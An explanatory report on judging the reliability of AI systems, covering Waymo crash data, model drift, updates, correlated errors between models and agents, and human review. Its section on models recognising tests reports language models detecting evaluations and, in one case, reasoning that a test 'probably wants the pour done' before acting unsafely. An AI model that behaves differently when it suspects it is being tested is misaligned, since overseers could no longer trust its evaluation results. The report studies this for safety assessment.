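These differences are large, and chance cannot plausibly explain them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. For all crashes, the difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

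The comparison group affects the conclusion. Waymo compares its cars with a group that includes drunk and distracted drivers. This is appropriate for asking whether the cars improve on today's traffic, but it is a lower standard than a careful professional driver. A report from Hunter College in New York and the group Open Plans compared Waymo's cars with the city's ride-hail drivers. It found fewer injury crashes overall but 1.5 times the rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, points out that a single incident accounts for a third of the higher rate. Without that incident the ratio would be 1.0, so this comparison cannot settle the matter.

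Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a fleet with no deaths would fall just short of showing that it was no worse. Waymo says it has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. Its record does support claims about injuries and serious injuries, but only on city streets in places with little snow.

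Waymo's figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo says, correctly, that dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics. If one release drove 32 million miles without a serious crash, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the release's serious crash rate was at least 56% lower than that of human drivers, but not that it was at least 95% lower. The pooled figure is evidence of how well Waymo has developed and released software, and it applies to next month's release only if the company keeps doing that equally well.

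A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator began examining whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A car can pass many stopped buses before it hits a child, so this danger might not appear in crash figures for years.

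### When the world changes and the model doesn't

Even a perfect test result becomes less reliable if conditions change. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis et al., 2017) measured this over nine years in American veterans' hospitals. The researchers trained seven models, including a neural network, to estimate each patient's risk of sudden kidney damage in hospital, using data from patients admitted in 2003. They then left the models unchanged and compared their estimates with later patients' outcomes.

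All seven models increasingly overestimated the risk, although the neural network and another machine-learning method held up better than the traditional statistical ones. The models still ranked patients from low risk to high about as well as before, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

The difference matters if doctors act on the number itself. Suppose a hospital gives extra tests to everyone with a risk above 6%. A patient whose real risk has fallen to 5% but whose estimate is 8% will get tests the hospital did not intend.

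Drift in this study happened over years, so annual checks could have caught much of it. But a heatwave or a new electricity tariff could put the grid adviser outside its tested conditions within a week, so the operator should schedule the next test based on how quickly the adviser's inputs and errors are changing.

### Updates as repairs

Suppliers also often change the system itself before a long test is finished. If the adviser's supplier issued a new version every four months, each version would make 5,840 recommendations. Even with no dangerous failures, the operator could not claim with 95% confidence that any version's dangerous failure rate is below about 1 in 2,000 recommendations.

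*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires evidence from the same version of the software. It says that transferring data between versions of a learned component is probably infeasible, because engineers cannot explain what has changed inside the model. If a language model is provided as an online service, they may not even know that something has changed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the model's weights, hidden instructions, filters, document search and request routing as parts of the tested system. A supplier can change any of these without changing the product's name.

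Discarding all earlier evidence after an update seems too strict, since most updates are small. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends starting with the old system's reliability and estimating the effect of the change. It warns that uncertainty about the change often outweighs everything learned from the old data, and that simply pooling old and new data makes engineers overconfident.

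Suppose the old adviser made 30,000 recommendations without a dangerous failure, but engineers think there is a 5% chance that the update introduced a fault that causes a dangerous failure once in 1,000 recommendations. The old record cannot lower that chance, because the operator collected it before the update. The new version would have to make about 1,650 recommendations without a dangerous failure, which would take about five weeks, to bring the chance down to 1%.

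Reliability-growth models take a more optimistic view by treating each update as a repair. In one standard model, a program starts with a faults, each of which shows up at a rate of b per month, and engineers remove every fault they see. After t months,

failures per month = a × b × e^(−bt).

A program with 50 faults and b = 0.1 would at first fail five times a month. After a year, it would have 15 faults left and fail about 1.5 times a month. A forecast like this can help a company decide how much more testing to do.

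Zhao and colleagues applied growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, a period with many software updates. They found that the models could help engineers plan tests if someone keeps checking the forecasts against what happened and correcting them. Mishra and colleagues mention a version for AI that adds a constant failure rate to the falling one, since some errors will remain however often engineers retrain the AI model. Both uses are sensible, but neither justifies extrapolating the curve to failure rates far below any that engineers have observed.

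The assumption most likely to fail is that a repair adds no new faults. Replacing a pump's seal doesn't change its motor, but retraining a model can change its output on any input. If an old model makes 500 errors on 10,000 images and its replacement makes 400, the replacement may have corrected 300 of the old errors and introduced 200 new ones. Accuracy would be higher, but doctors who had learned to distrust the old model on certain images would face 200 errors they don't expect.

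An update is most likely to make things worse for a particular user when the supplier selects it by average performance, the user's cases are rare in the supplier's tests, and people or software have adapted to the old version's mistakes. A hospital with an unusual scanner and a grid operator on an island are both in this position.

### Change plans for medical AI

Medical regulators have had to decide which updates need a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. A company that follows an approved plan can make the changes listed in it without another submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

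In the three parts of a plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The second part covers the data, the retraining method, the performance the new version has to reach, and how the company will release it and inform users. The device has to keep its intended use, so a plan for a model that detects lung tumours could allow retraining on images from a new scanner but not a switch to diagnosing pneumonia.

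The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that keep learning in use. If the provider specified a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change is not a "substantial modification" and does not require a new assessment.

These plans make the company commit to a standard before it sees the result, which is better than deciding afterwards whether a new version is good enough. The strength of the evidence still depends on the size of the test. If a new model finds 455 of 500 tumours, its measured sensitivity is 91%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 88% to 93%. With so few cases, requiring the new version to be "no worse" than an old one with 92% sensitivity would mean little.

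Repeated attempts weaken the test further. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the company tries 20 independent bad versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images, and make the company report the versions that failed.

### When a model recognises the test

Everything so far depends on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. That is a safe assumption for a pump, which cannot detect that it is on a test bench. But in 2015 regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode. Language models can also detect tests, even if their developers did not intend it.

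Several studies have measured how well models can tell tests from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models told records of tests and real use apart better than chance, although the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a simple statistical classifier could identify test prompts from a model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the classifier picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time in each of the six models studied.

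A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *SayDo* (2026) gives models dangerous tasks both as single questions and as continuous control of a simulated robot. Among the tasks where researchers could read the model's reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of the single questions but only 6% of the robot tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the cases of apparent suspicion. It acted unsafely in 24% of the tasks where it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of the others.

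An obviously dangerous request could explain that gap by making a model both more suspicious and more careful, in which case the suspicion itself would have no effect. The researchers found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one task, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the pour.

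Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested have produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found at most small effects on the answers of freely available models. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the task, so a developer cannot assume that a reassuring result for another model applies to its own.

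When a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

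A simple calculation shows what is at stake for rare failures. Suppose a model recognises a share q of tests and always behaves safely in those. If its dangerous failure rate in real use is p, its failure rate in tests will be only p × (1 − q), so the number of tests required becomes

n ≈ 3 / [p × (1 − q)].

Showing that dangerous failures occur less than once in 10,000 uses takes 300,000 tests instead of 30,000 if the model recognises 90% of them as tests. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. This is the worst case, and the evidence above does not show that current models behave this way. More testing always helps with a pump, but more testing of the same kind cannot rule out this worst case for a model.

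The best remedy is to make the test resemble real use as closely as possible. European regulators now measure car emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. A company could give a new AI agent copies of real requests and block its actions before they take effect, although an agent that checks the results of its work might notice the blocking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes another option, from a 2025 study in which Hua and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They had trained that model to act differently in tests, so they knew what to look for. Most hospitals and grid operators also couldn't make such adjustments themselves, because they have no access to the internal activity of the models they buy.

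The grid adviser's forecasting model is much less of a concern, because its inputs are weather and demand figures and the operator can replay real ones exactly. The language model that writes the explanations could detect a test, so the operator should check a random sample of the explanations that accompanied actual recommendations.

### What would justify carrying a result to a new version

A supplier's assurance that an update is minor is weak evidence. Running both versions on the same inputs gives the operator much better evidence. Suppose the operator replays last year's 17,520 cases, and the two versions' recommendations differ by more than 50 megawatts in 600 of them. Engineers can review those 600 in detail. In the other 16,920, the recommendations were nearly the same, so the old version's record still applies to cases like those.

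The replay cannot cover conditions that did not occur last year, so the operator should add earlier storms, rare faults and every failure it has recorded to the replay, then run both versions side by side on live data for a season. The comparison is harder for a language model because its wording changes between runs even when the version stays the same. The operator would have to run each case several times and compare how often each version fails.

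A record of earlier updates would help too. If a supplier could show that none of its last 20 updates had made any user's dangerous failures more frequent, the operator could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of such updates do. The operator could then shorten its testing of a new update, but not skip it. The claim would require suppliers to publish their failed updates and to keep making updates of the same kind. A change to a new model should start a new record.

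Some evidence, such as the proof that a separate program enforces a minimum reserve, does not depend on the model. For the rest, the operator needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce every change, keep the old version available while the operator compares it with the new one, and let the operator refuse an update until the tests are finished.

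## Does redundancy work when components share training data and suppliers?

A second pump is a good backup for the first as long as the two fail independently. Independence is a fair assumption for parts that wear out, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it does not automatically hold for software, whose faults come from its design.

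A grid operator might want a second forecasting model to back up its AI adviser, or a second language model to check the adviser's explanations. A copy of the first forecasting model would repeat its errors. A different model may have learned from the same weather records and make some of the same errors, so its value as a backup depends on how often both models are wrong on the same case.

### What a shared cause costs

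Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to allow for common-cause failures. Suppose a system has two channels, either of which can do the job, and each fails with probability p. A share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both channels. Then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

If two redundant channels each fail 1% of the time and share no causes of failure, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about 0.11% of the time (0.1% from shared causes plus 0.0081% from independent failures that coincide), or about eleven times as often.

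Almost all of that comes from the shared causes, so a third channel would lower the figure only to 0.10%. If the three channels were independent, they would all fail together once in a million demands. Cutting β from 10% to 1% would bring the two-channel figure down to 0.02%, which is why engineers give backup pumps separate power lines and put them in separate rooms. For hardware, they typically use values of β between 1% and 10%.

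### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system. Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million test inputs.

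The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. The counts imply that a vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, while a single program would fail on 19 times as many. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

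Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson) answered that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to their causes and concluded that small changes, such as using different programming languages, would do little to prevent shared failures. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still called the extent of the problem debatable.

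Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how programmers who never meet can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Then, across all inputs,

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each program fails 10% of the time on a difficult tenth of inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails 1% of the time overall, but two programs fail together 0.1% of the time, ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. For forecasting models, still and foggy mornings could be the difficult tenth, because every model would have had few of them to learn from.

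Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying N-version programming again now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Its success will depend partly on whether the models make different mistakes.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Different language models choose the same wrong answer much more often than by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

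A system that compares two models can raise an alarm only if their answers differ. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions, and half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 5% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the comparison misses errors on 3% of all questions. If the models erred independently and each chose at random among three wrong answers, it would miss errors on only about 0.3%.

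Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this pattern holds, an operator that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will have fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors will go undetected when the two models' outputs are compared.

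Flawed tests may explain part of the pattern. A very good model gets most fair questions right, so questions with a faulty answer key make up a larger share of its recorded errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the study attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. This weakens the evidence that better models share more blind spots, but it is unlikely to explain an average agreement of 42% across hundreds of models.

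Newer models share errors too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same answer more often than expected, even after allowing for each model's preferred wrong answers. This held for all three Claude models and was statistically significant for two. The third comparison rested on only 12 questions. The models were also highly confident in these shared errors, so an operator could not rely on low confidence to reveal them.

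A second model that grades the first one's work has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used language models as judges and found that they overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. The judges also underrated more accurate models. A hospital that uses one model to estimate another's error rate therefore needs a sample of cases that people have checked.

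Older types of machine learning models also make correlated errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a study by McDonnell and others of such models, applied to network intrusions and hospital readmissions. Although the models used different methods, joint errors were 3.5 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

### Agents that work together

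Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested how much changing the model helps. They gave 18,000 simulated retail and banking tasks, such as applying a refund policy, to pairs of AI agents. The first agent always ran Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and passed its work to the second. They varied the second agent's model and scored both agents with fixed rules.

| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured |
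|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Smaller model from the same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Google model | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When both agents ran the same model, the second failed on 92% of the tasks where the first failed. With the Google model, the figure was 87%. Using a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures, but using one from a different company made no consistent further difference. The smaller Mistral model was also less capable, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a worse one.

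Some of these joint failures probably happened because the second agent received bad work from the first. But failures were also strongly linked between agents that never saw each other's output. The high rates may partly reflect the choice of small models and of tasks that they failed more than a third of the time. In a smaller test, xAI's Grok 4.5 was the first agent and failed only 33 of 1,901 tasks, but the second agent also failed all 33.

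Shared failures help when a job needs both agents to succeed, and hurt when either agent could do it alone. Mishra and colleagues' product formula multiplies the agents' reliabilities, which predicts that two copies of the Mistral model would both succeed on 38% of tasks. They both succeeded on 60%, because their failures overlapped. If only one copy had to succeed, assuming independent failures would make the pair look much safer than it is.

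Individual failure rates are little help in estimating a system's overall reliability unless its components are assumed to fail independently. Two channels that each fail 1% of the time could fail together anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time might never all succeed at once.

Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring how often groups of agents succeed on the same tasks, then calculating the worst overall reliability consistent with those measurements. For four agents on 717 tasks, data on pairs gave a lower bound of 25% on the success rate, with 95% confidence. Adding data on groups of three raised the bound to 41%. All four agents succeeded on 53% of the tasks. The method is useful when an operator has run only parts of the system together. If the operator can run the whole system on enough tasks, counting the successes is better.

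The researchers advise against using a standard statistical model of dependence to fill the gap. In their simulation, such a model matched the data on single agents and pairs but was wrong about all the agents together. Its lower limit should have been correct in 95% of trials, but it was correct in 36% with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the uncertainty range around a wrong estimate.

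### Information lost between agents

A second agent is more useful if it has information the first one lacked. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) considers a service centre with 12 appointments and enough capacity for 11. An outside provider could take the remaining one. For each appointment, a specialist agent reads a record of compatible providers and sends the coordinator a one-word report.

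The report could give either the availability of one named provider or whether any provider is free, and both versions would be accurate and equally short. If the named provider is free, the plan is complete, but if not, the coordinator may not learn that another provider is free. If the report instead confirms that some provider is free, the coordinator knows which record to open. Checking either report for accuracy would not show which of these facts the coordinator had lost.

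In a small experiment, Ao and colleagues had one agent draft plans for eight such cases from the reports, and it got five right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, because the first agent had already made the best decisions those reports allowed. This reviewer could have caught an arithmetic mistake if the draft had contained one. A reviewer that could open the original records read an average of 2.25 more records per case and got all eight right.

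Pan and colleagues add that the layout of a group of agents affects how it can fail. Agents in a chain can drop details each time one summarises the previous agent's work. A central coordinator is a single point of failure, and agents that all communicate with one another can reach a false consensus. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that safeguards on each agent cannot prevent such group failures by themselves. One simple precaution is to record each agent's judgement before it sees the others'.

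### One module's errors trigger another's

Components that do different jobs can also fail together, because one uses the other's output. In research that Pan and colleagues summarise, Fenglian Pan and others (2024) studied three modules in a self-driving car's perception system. One finds objects in the camera image, another places objects in three dimensions, and the third works out where the car is. The model for the error rate of module m is

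λ_m(t) = λ_m⁰(t) + Σ λ_{m,n}(t), summed over every other module n.

The first term is the module's own error rate at time t. The second is the additional rate triggered by earlier errors in the other modules.

Suppose the three-dimensional module produces one error an hour by itself. The camera module produces two, and each camera error triggers, on average, half an error in the three-dimensional module, so that module produces two errors an hour in total. An engineer who looked only at this total would try to repair the three-dimensional module, even though half its errors start in the camera module.

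The researchers injected errors into the modules in a simulator, under varying weather, so they knew where each error began. The model in which an error in one module can trigger errors in another fit the results better than models that treated each module's errors as independent. The simulation supports tracing errors between modules, but it doesn't show how often errors spread on real roads.

### One supplier, many operators

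Suppose 50 grid operators each lose their AI adviser on one day in 1,000. If their systems are unrelated, two or more operators lose it on the same day about one day in 850, and ten almost never lose it together. If all 50 depend on one supplier whose outages cause every loss, they all lose it together on one day in 1,000. Each operator's records would look the same in both cases. The difference matters because neighbouring operators send each other power in an emergency, which is harder if they all have problems at once.

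Conventional software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. A spare computer was no help if it had installed the same update. Pendleton and colleagues warned earlier that year about society's dependence on a few cloud companies, and say several large outages since then have confirmed their warning. They also see investment in AI concentrating in a few companies.

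Using a large supplier can still be sensible. The supplier may have fewer outages than a small utility's own servers, and it can correct a fault for every customer at once. The operator fails less often but is more likely to fail at the same time as other operators. Regulators have more reason than any single operator to worry about these simultaneous failures.

Wrong answers can also affect many organisations at once. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if every employer had ranked applicants at random. Some of those without interviews were presumably unsuitable, so errors do not explain the whole difference. But a suitable applicant whom one model underrated would have had a lower chance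 of an interview elsewhere than the number of employers suggests.

Products from two different companies may still not be independent. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Operators should therefore ask which model and cloud each product runs on, and compare the products' errors directly.

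### Which differences help

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in 1989 to systems built by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the chances that methods A and B fail on an input,

P(both fail) = average θ_A × average θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

If system A fails more often on foggy mornings and system B on hot afternoons, their failure probabilities have a negative covariance across conditions, and the two fail together less often than independent systems would. An operator should therefore look for a backup that tends to fail on different cases from the primary system, even if it is somewhat less accurate overall.

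The studies above support giving a reviewer access to the original information, though this evidence comes from only eight cases. They also support using a different model, but the benefit was small in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment. The evidence is inconclusive on whether using a model from a different company helps further.

There are good engineering reasons to use different kinds of sensors and physics-based calculations. Glare, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. The studies above do not measure the benefit, however, and sensor data must also stay separate long enough for the redundancy to help. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, but it still hit Elaine Herzberg because one program combined their data and kept discarding the record of her earlier movement.

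For the grid adviser, a physical calculation could reject a solar forecast higher than the sun's position allows. This check would not share the model's training errors, but it would miss forecasts that are wrong yet physically possible. A second weather supplier could help too, unless both suppliers start from the same national weather service's forecast.

The operator can measure the benefit of redundancy by running both systems on the same cases and counting joint failures. Suppose that over a year the adviser recommends dangerously little reserve 40 times, a second model does so 50 times, and both do so in the same half hour 12 times. If these failures were independent, a joint failure would be expected about once in nine years. But if controllers always used the higher recommendation, dangerous shortfalls would still drop from 40 a year to 12, though the operator would have to hold more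 reserve.

With only 40 failures, the share that the second model also misses could be from about 17% to 47%. Ten similar operators with the same pair of models could pool 400 failures in a year and narrow this to roughly 26% to 35%. They would need to record every case, including those where only one model failed, and repeat the comparison whenever either supplier changed its model.

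## Does human oversight make the combined system more reliable?

A controller who reviews the grid adviser's recommendations is a backup, like a second model, and helps only when the adviser is wrong and the controller is right. The controller can also do harm by replacing a good recommendation with a bad one. The question is whether the adviser and the controller together make fewer dangerous errors than either would alone.

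### The case for a human check, and Bainbridge's objection

People often know things that a model doesn't. A controller may have heard by phone that a power station has a damaged turbine, or may remember what happened on a similar morning two winters ago. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, contrasts automatic controls, which measure a fixed set of quantities precisely, with people, who observe less precisely but take in many kinds of information. Because of these differences, people and automatic controls should often fail on different cases, which is what an operator wants from a backup.

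Accident statistics are incomplete evidence about human reliability because they leave out the accidents that people prevent. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that human failure is responsible for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry.

The classic argument for caution is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. A takeover usually happens when something unusual has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary work, but the operator has had less practice since the machine arrived.

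Operators who only monitor a plant can also lose track of its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring has to develop that understanding during the emergency. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on staff who had learned to run plants manually, and that later generations would never have those skills.

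Monitoring is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. The safety driver in the Tempe crash had a similar monitoring job. Making people write down the readings does not solve the problem, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

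Her most fundamental objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong. This is less of a problem when checking a decision is easier than making it. A controller who could not produce the adviser's forecast can still see that 300 megawatts of reserve would not cover the loss of a 1,000-megawatt cable. But a reserve figure of 1,000 megawatts on a day that needs 1,200 would look normal.

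### How human reliability analysis works

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to err in a task and identifies what makes errors more or less likely. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the American nuclear industry in the draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

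To apply it to the controller's review, an analyst would:

1. List the steps, such as checking the date of the weather file, comparing the recommendation with a similar day, and accepting or changing it.
2. Give each step a nominal error probability, which is a starting value for ordinary conditions.
3. Adjust these values for performance-shaping factors, such as stress, training, time pressure and the layout of the screen.
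4. Estimate dependence, meaning how much a failure at one step raises the chance of failure at the next.
5. Combine the steps in a tree, including the chance that somebody catches the error later.

Swain and Guttmann suggest that a person checking someone else's work with a written checklist has a 10% chance of missing an error. They put it at 20% without a checklist and at 5% for a special, one-off check, because people pay more attention to an unusual request. The figure falls to 1% if the checker takes their own measurements.

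Suppose 2% of the grid adviser's recommendations are wrong and the controller misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent of the adviser's errors, 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of recommendations are still wrong after the controller's review.

That assumption is optimistic. Swain and Guttmann point out that a checker who believes an operator is reliable expects the work to be correct, and will often fail to "see" even an obvious error. THERP has five levels of dependence for such situations, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write as one formula:

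P(second failure, given the first) = a + (1 − a) × k.

k is the probability of the second failure if the two failures are independent, and a is the degree of dependence. With high dependence, a is one half, so the formula becomes (1 + k) / 2. For the controller, k is 0.1, so the probability of the second failure is (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 55%. The table shows the results for all five levels of dependence, based on the adviser's 17,520 recommendations a year, about 350 of which are wrong.

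| Dependence | a | Errors the controller misses | Recommendations still wrong | Errors left per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 0.20% | 35 |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 0.29% | 51 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 0.46% | 80 |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 1.10% | 193 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2.00% | 350 |

The formula was made for successive human tasks, so applying it to an AI system and its reviewer extends it. Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence when one person does a job while another reads out the instructions and checks the work. A controller who reads a fluent explanation before judging the number is in a similar position, but nobody has shown that the same value of *a* applies.

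The table also leaves out good recommendations that the controller spoils. If e is the adviser's error rate, m the share of errors the controller misses and s the share of good recommendations the controller makes wrong, then

combined error rate = e × m + (1 − e) × s.

With high dependence, a controller who turned 1% of the good recommendations into errors would add about 172 errors a year to the 193 that the controller missed. The total of about 364 is slightly worse than the adviser's 350 without review. Review would reduce errors only if the controller spoiled fewer than 0.92% of good recommendations. If a better adviser erred only 0.2% of the time, that limit would fall to about 0.09%. A more accurate AI system therefore requires a more careful reviewer, and gives that reviewer fewer errors to learn from.

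### Where the numbers come from

Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that they had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. In the factory studies, inspectors found 30% to 90% of defects and did worst when defects were rare.

The dependence values are even less certain. Yang and Park report that the levels had no documented basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated new values from students running a simplified nuclear simulator. Across eight pairs of tasks, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from 12 to 16 runs, and both tasks failed in only one or two of them. These results are too uncertain to replace the old values, but they do give a reason to try several values instead of relying on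 one.

Better data exist for some tasks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a comparison of estimated error probabilities with the results of operators' simulator examinations. Operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks in those examinations, or 1.1%. The NRC cautioned that the results do not show how operators would perform in a real accident. Operators taking an exam also know that something is about to go wrong.

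Other critics object to the model itself. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) points out that established methods treat a control room as a single operator and multiply that person's error rate by fixed factors, although stress, workload and time pressure interact as an event unfolds. Herberger and Boring contrast THERP's fixed levels of dependence with the full statistical range, in which one error can also make the next less likely. For example, a controller who has just caught a bad recommendation may check the next one more carefully. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, addresses part of this problem by having analysts examine how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. For the adviser, an analyst would examine how a wrong but plausible number affects the controller's judgement.

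These criticisms rule out treating 1.1% as a prediction. The method is still useful for comparing designs, which is mainly what Swain and Guttmann intended it for. An analyst can be fairly confident that a controller who calculates a reserve independently will catch more errors than one who glances at the adviser's figure, even without knowing either detection rate.

Attempts to extend the method to AI, including Mishra and colleagues' Human-Centric AI Reliability Model, have not yet produced the missing numbers. Wen combines human error and machine failure by treating the control system and the operator as layers of protection, each of which reduces how often a hazard causes an accident. With the paper's typical values, a hazard that arises once a year would cause an accident once in 1,000 years if the control system fails 1% of the time and the operator misses 10% of alarms. This calculation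 again assumes that the layers fail independently. Most of what Wen calls AI is conventional process control, because controllers that learn from data were still on trial in the industry. *TEAM-SimHRA* uses language models to simulate control room teams, but the simulations can supply error rates only if someone shows that real teams make the same mistakes.

### Experiments with people and AI together

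The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

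The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, combining them with the AI improved on their results, but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse. This is consistent with the formula above, because a reviewer of a very accurate system has few errors to catch and many correct answers to change by mistake. Combinations also tended to lose performance on decision tasks and to do better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

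The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most involved weaker AI than operators can buy today. They also measured average performance, whereas a grid operator cares most about rare, dangerous errors. A controller who adds 20 megawatts to hundreds of sound recommendations but stops five dangerous ones may lower average accuracy and still be worth having.

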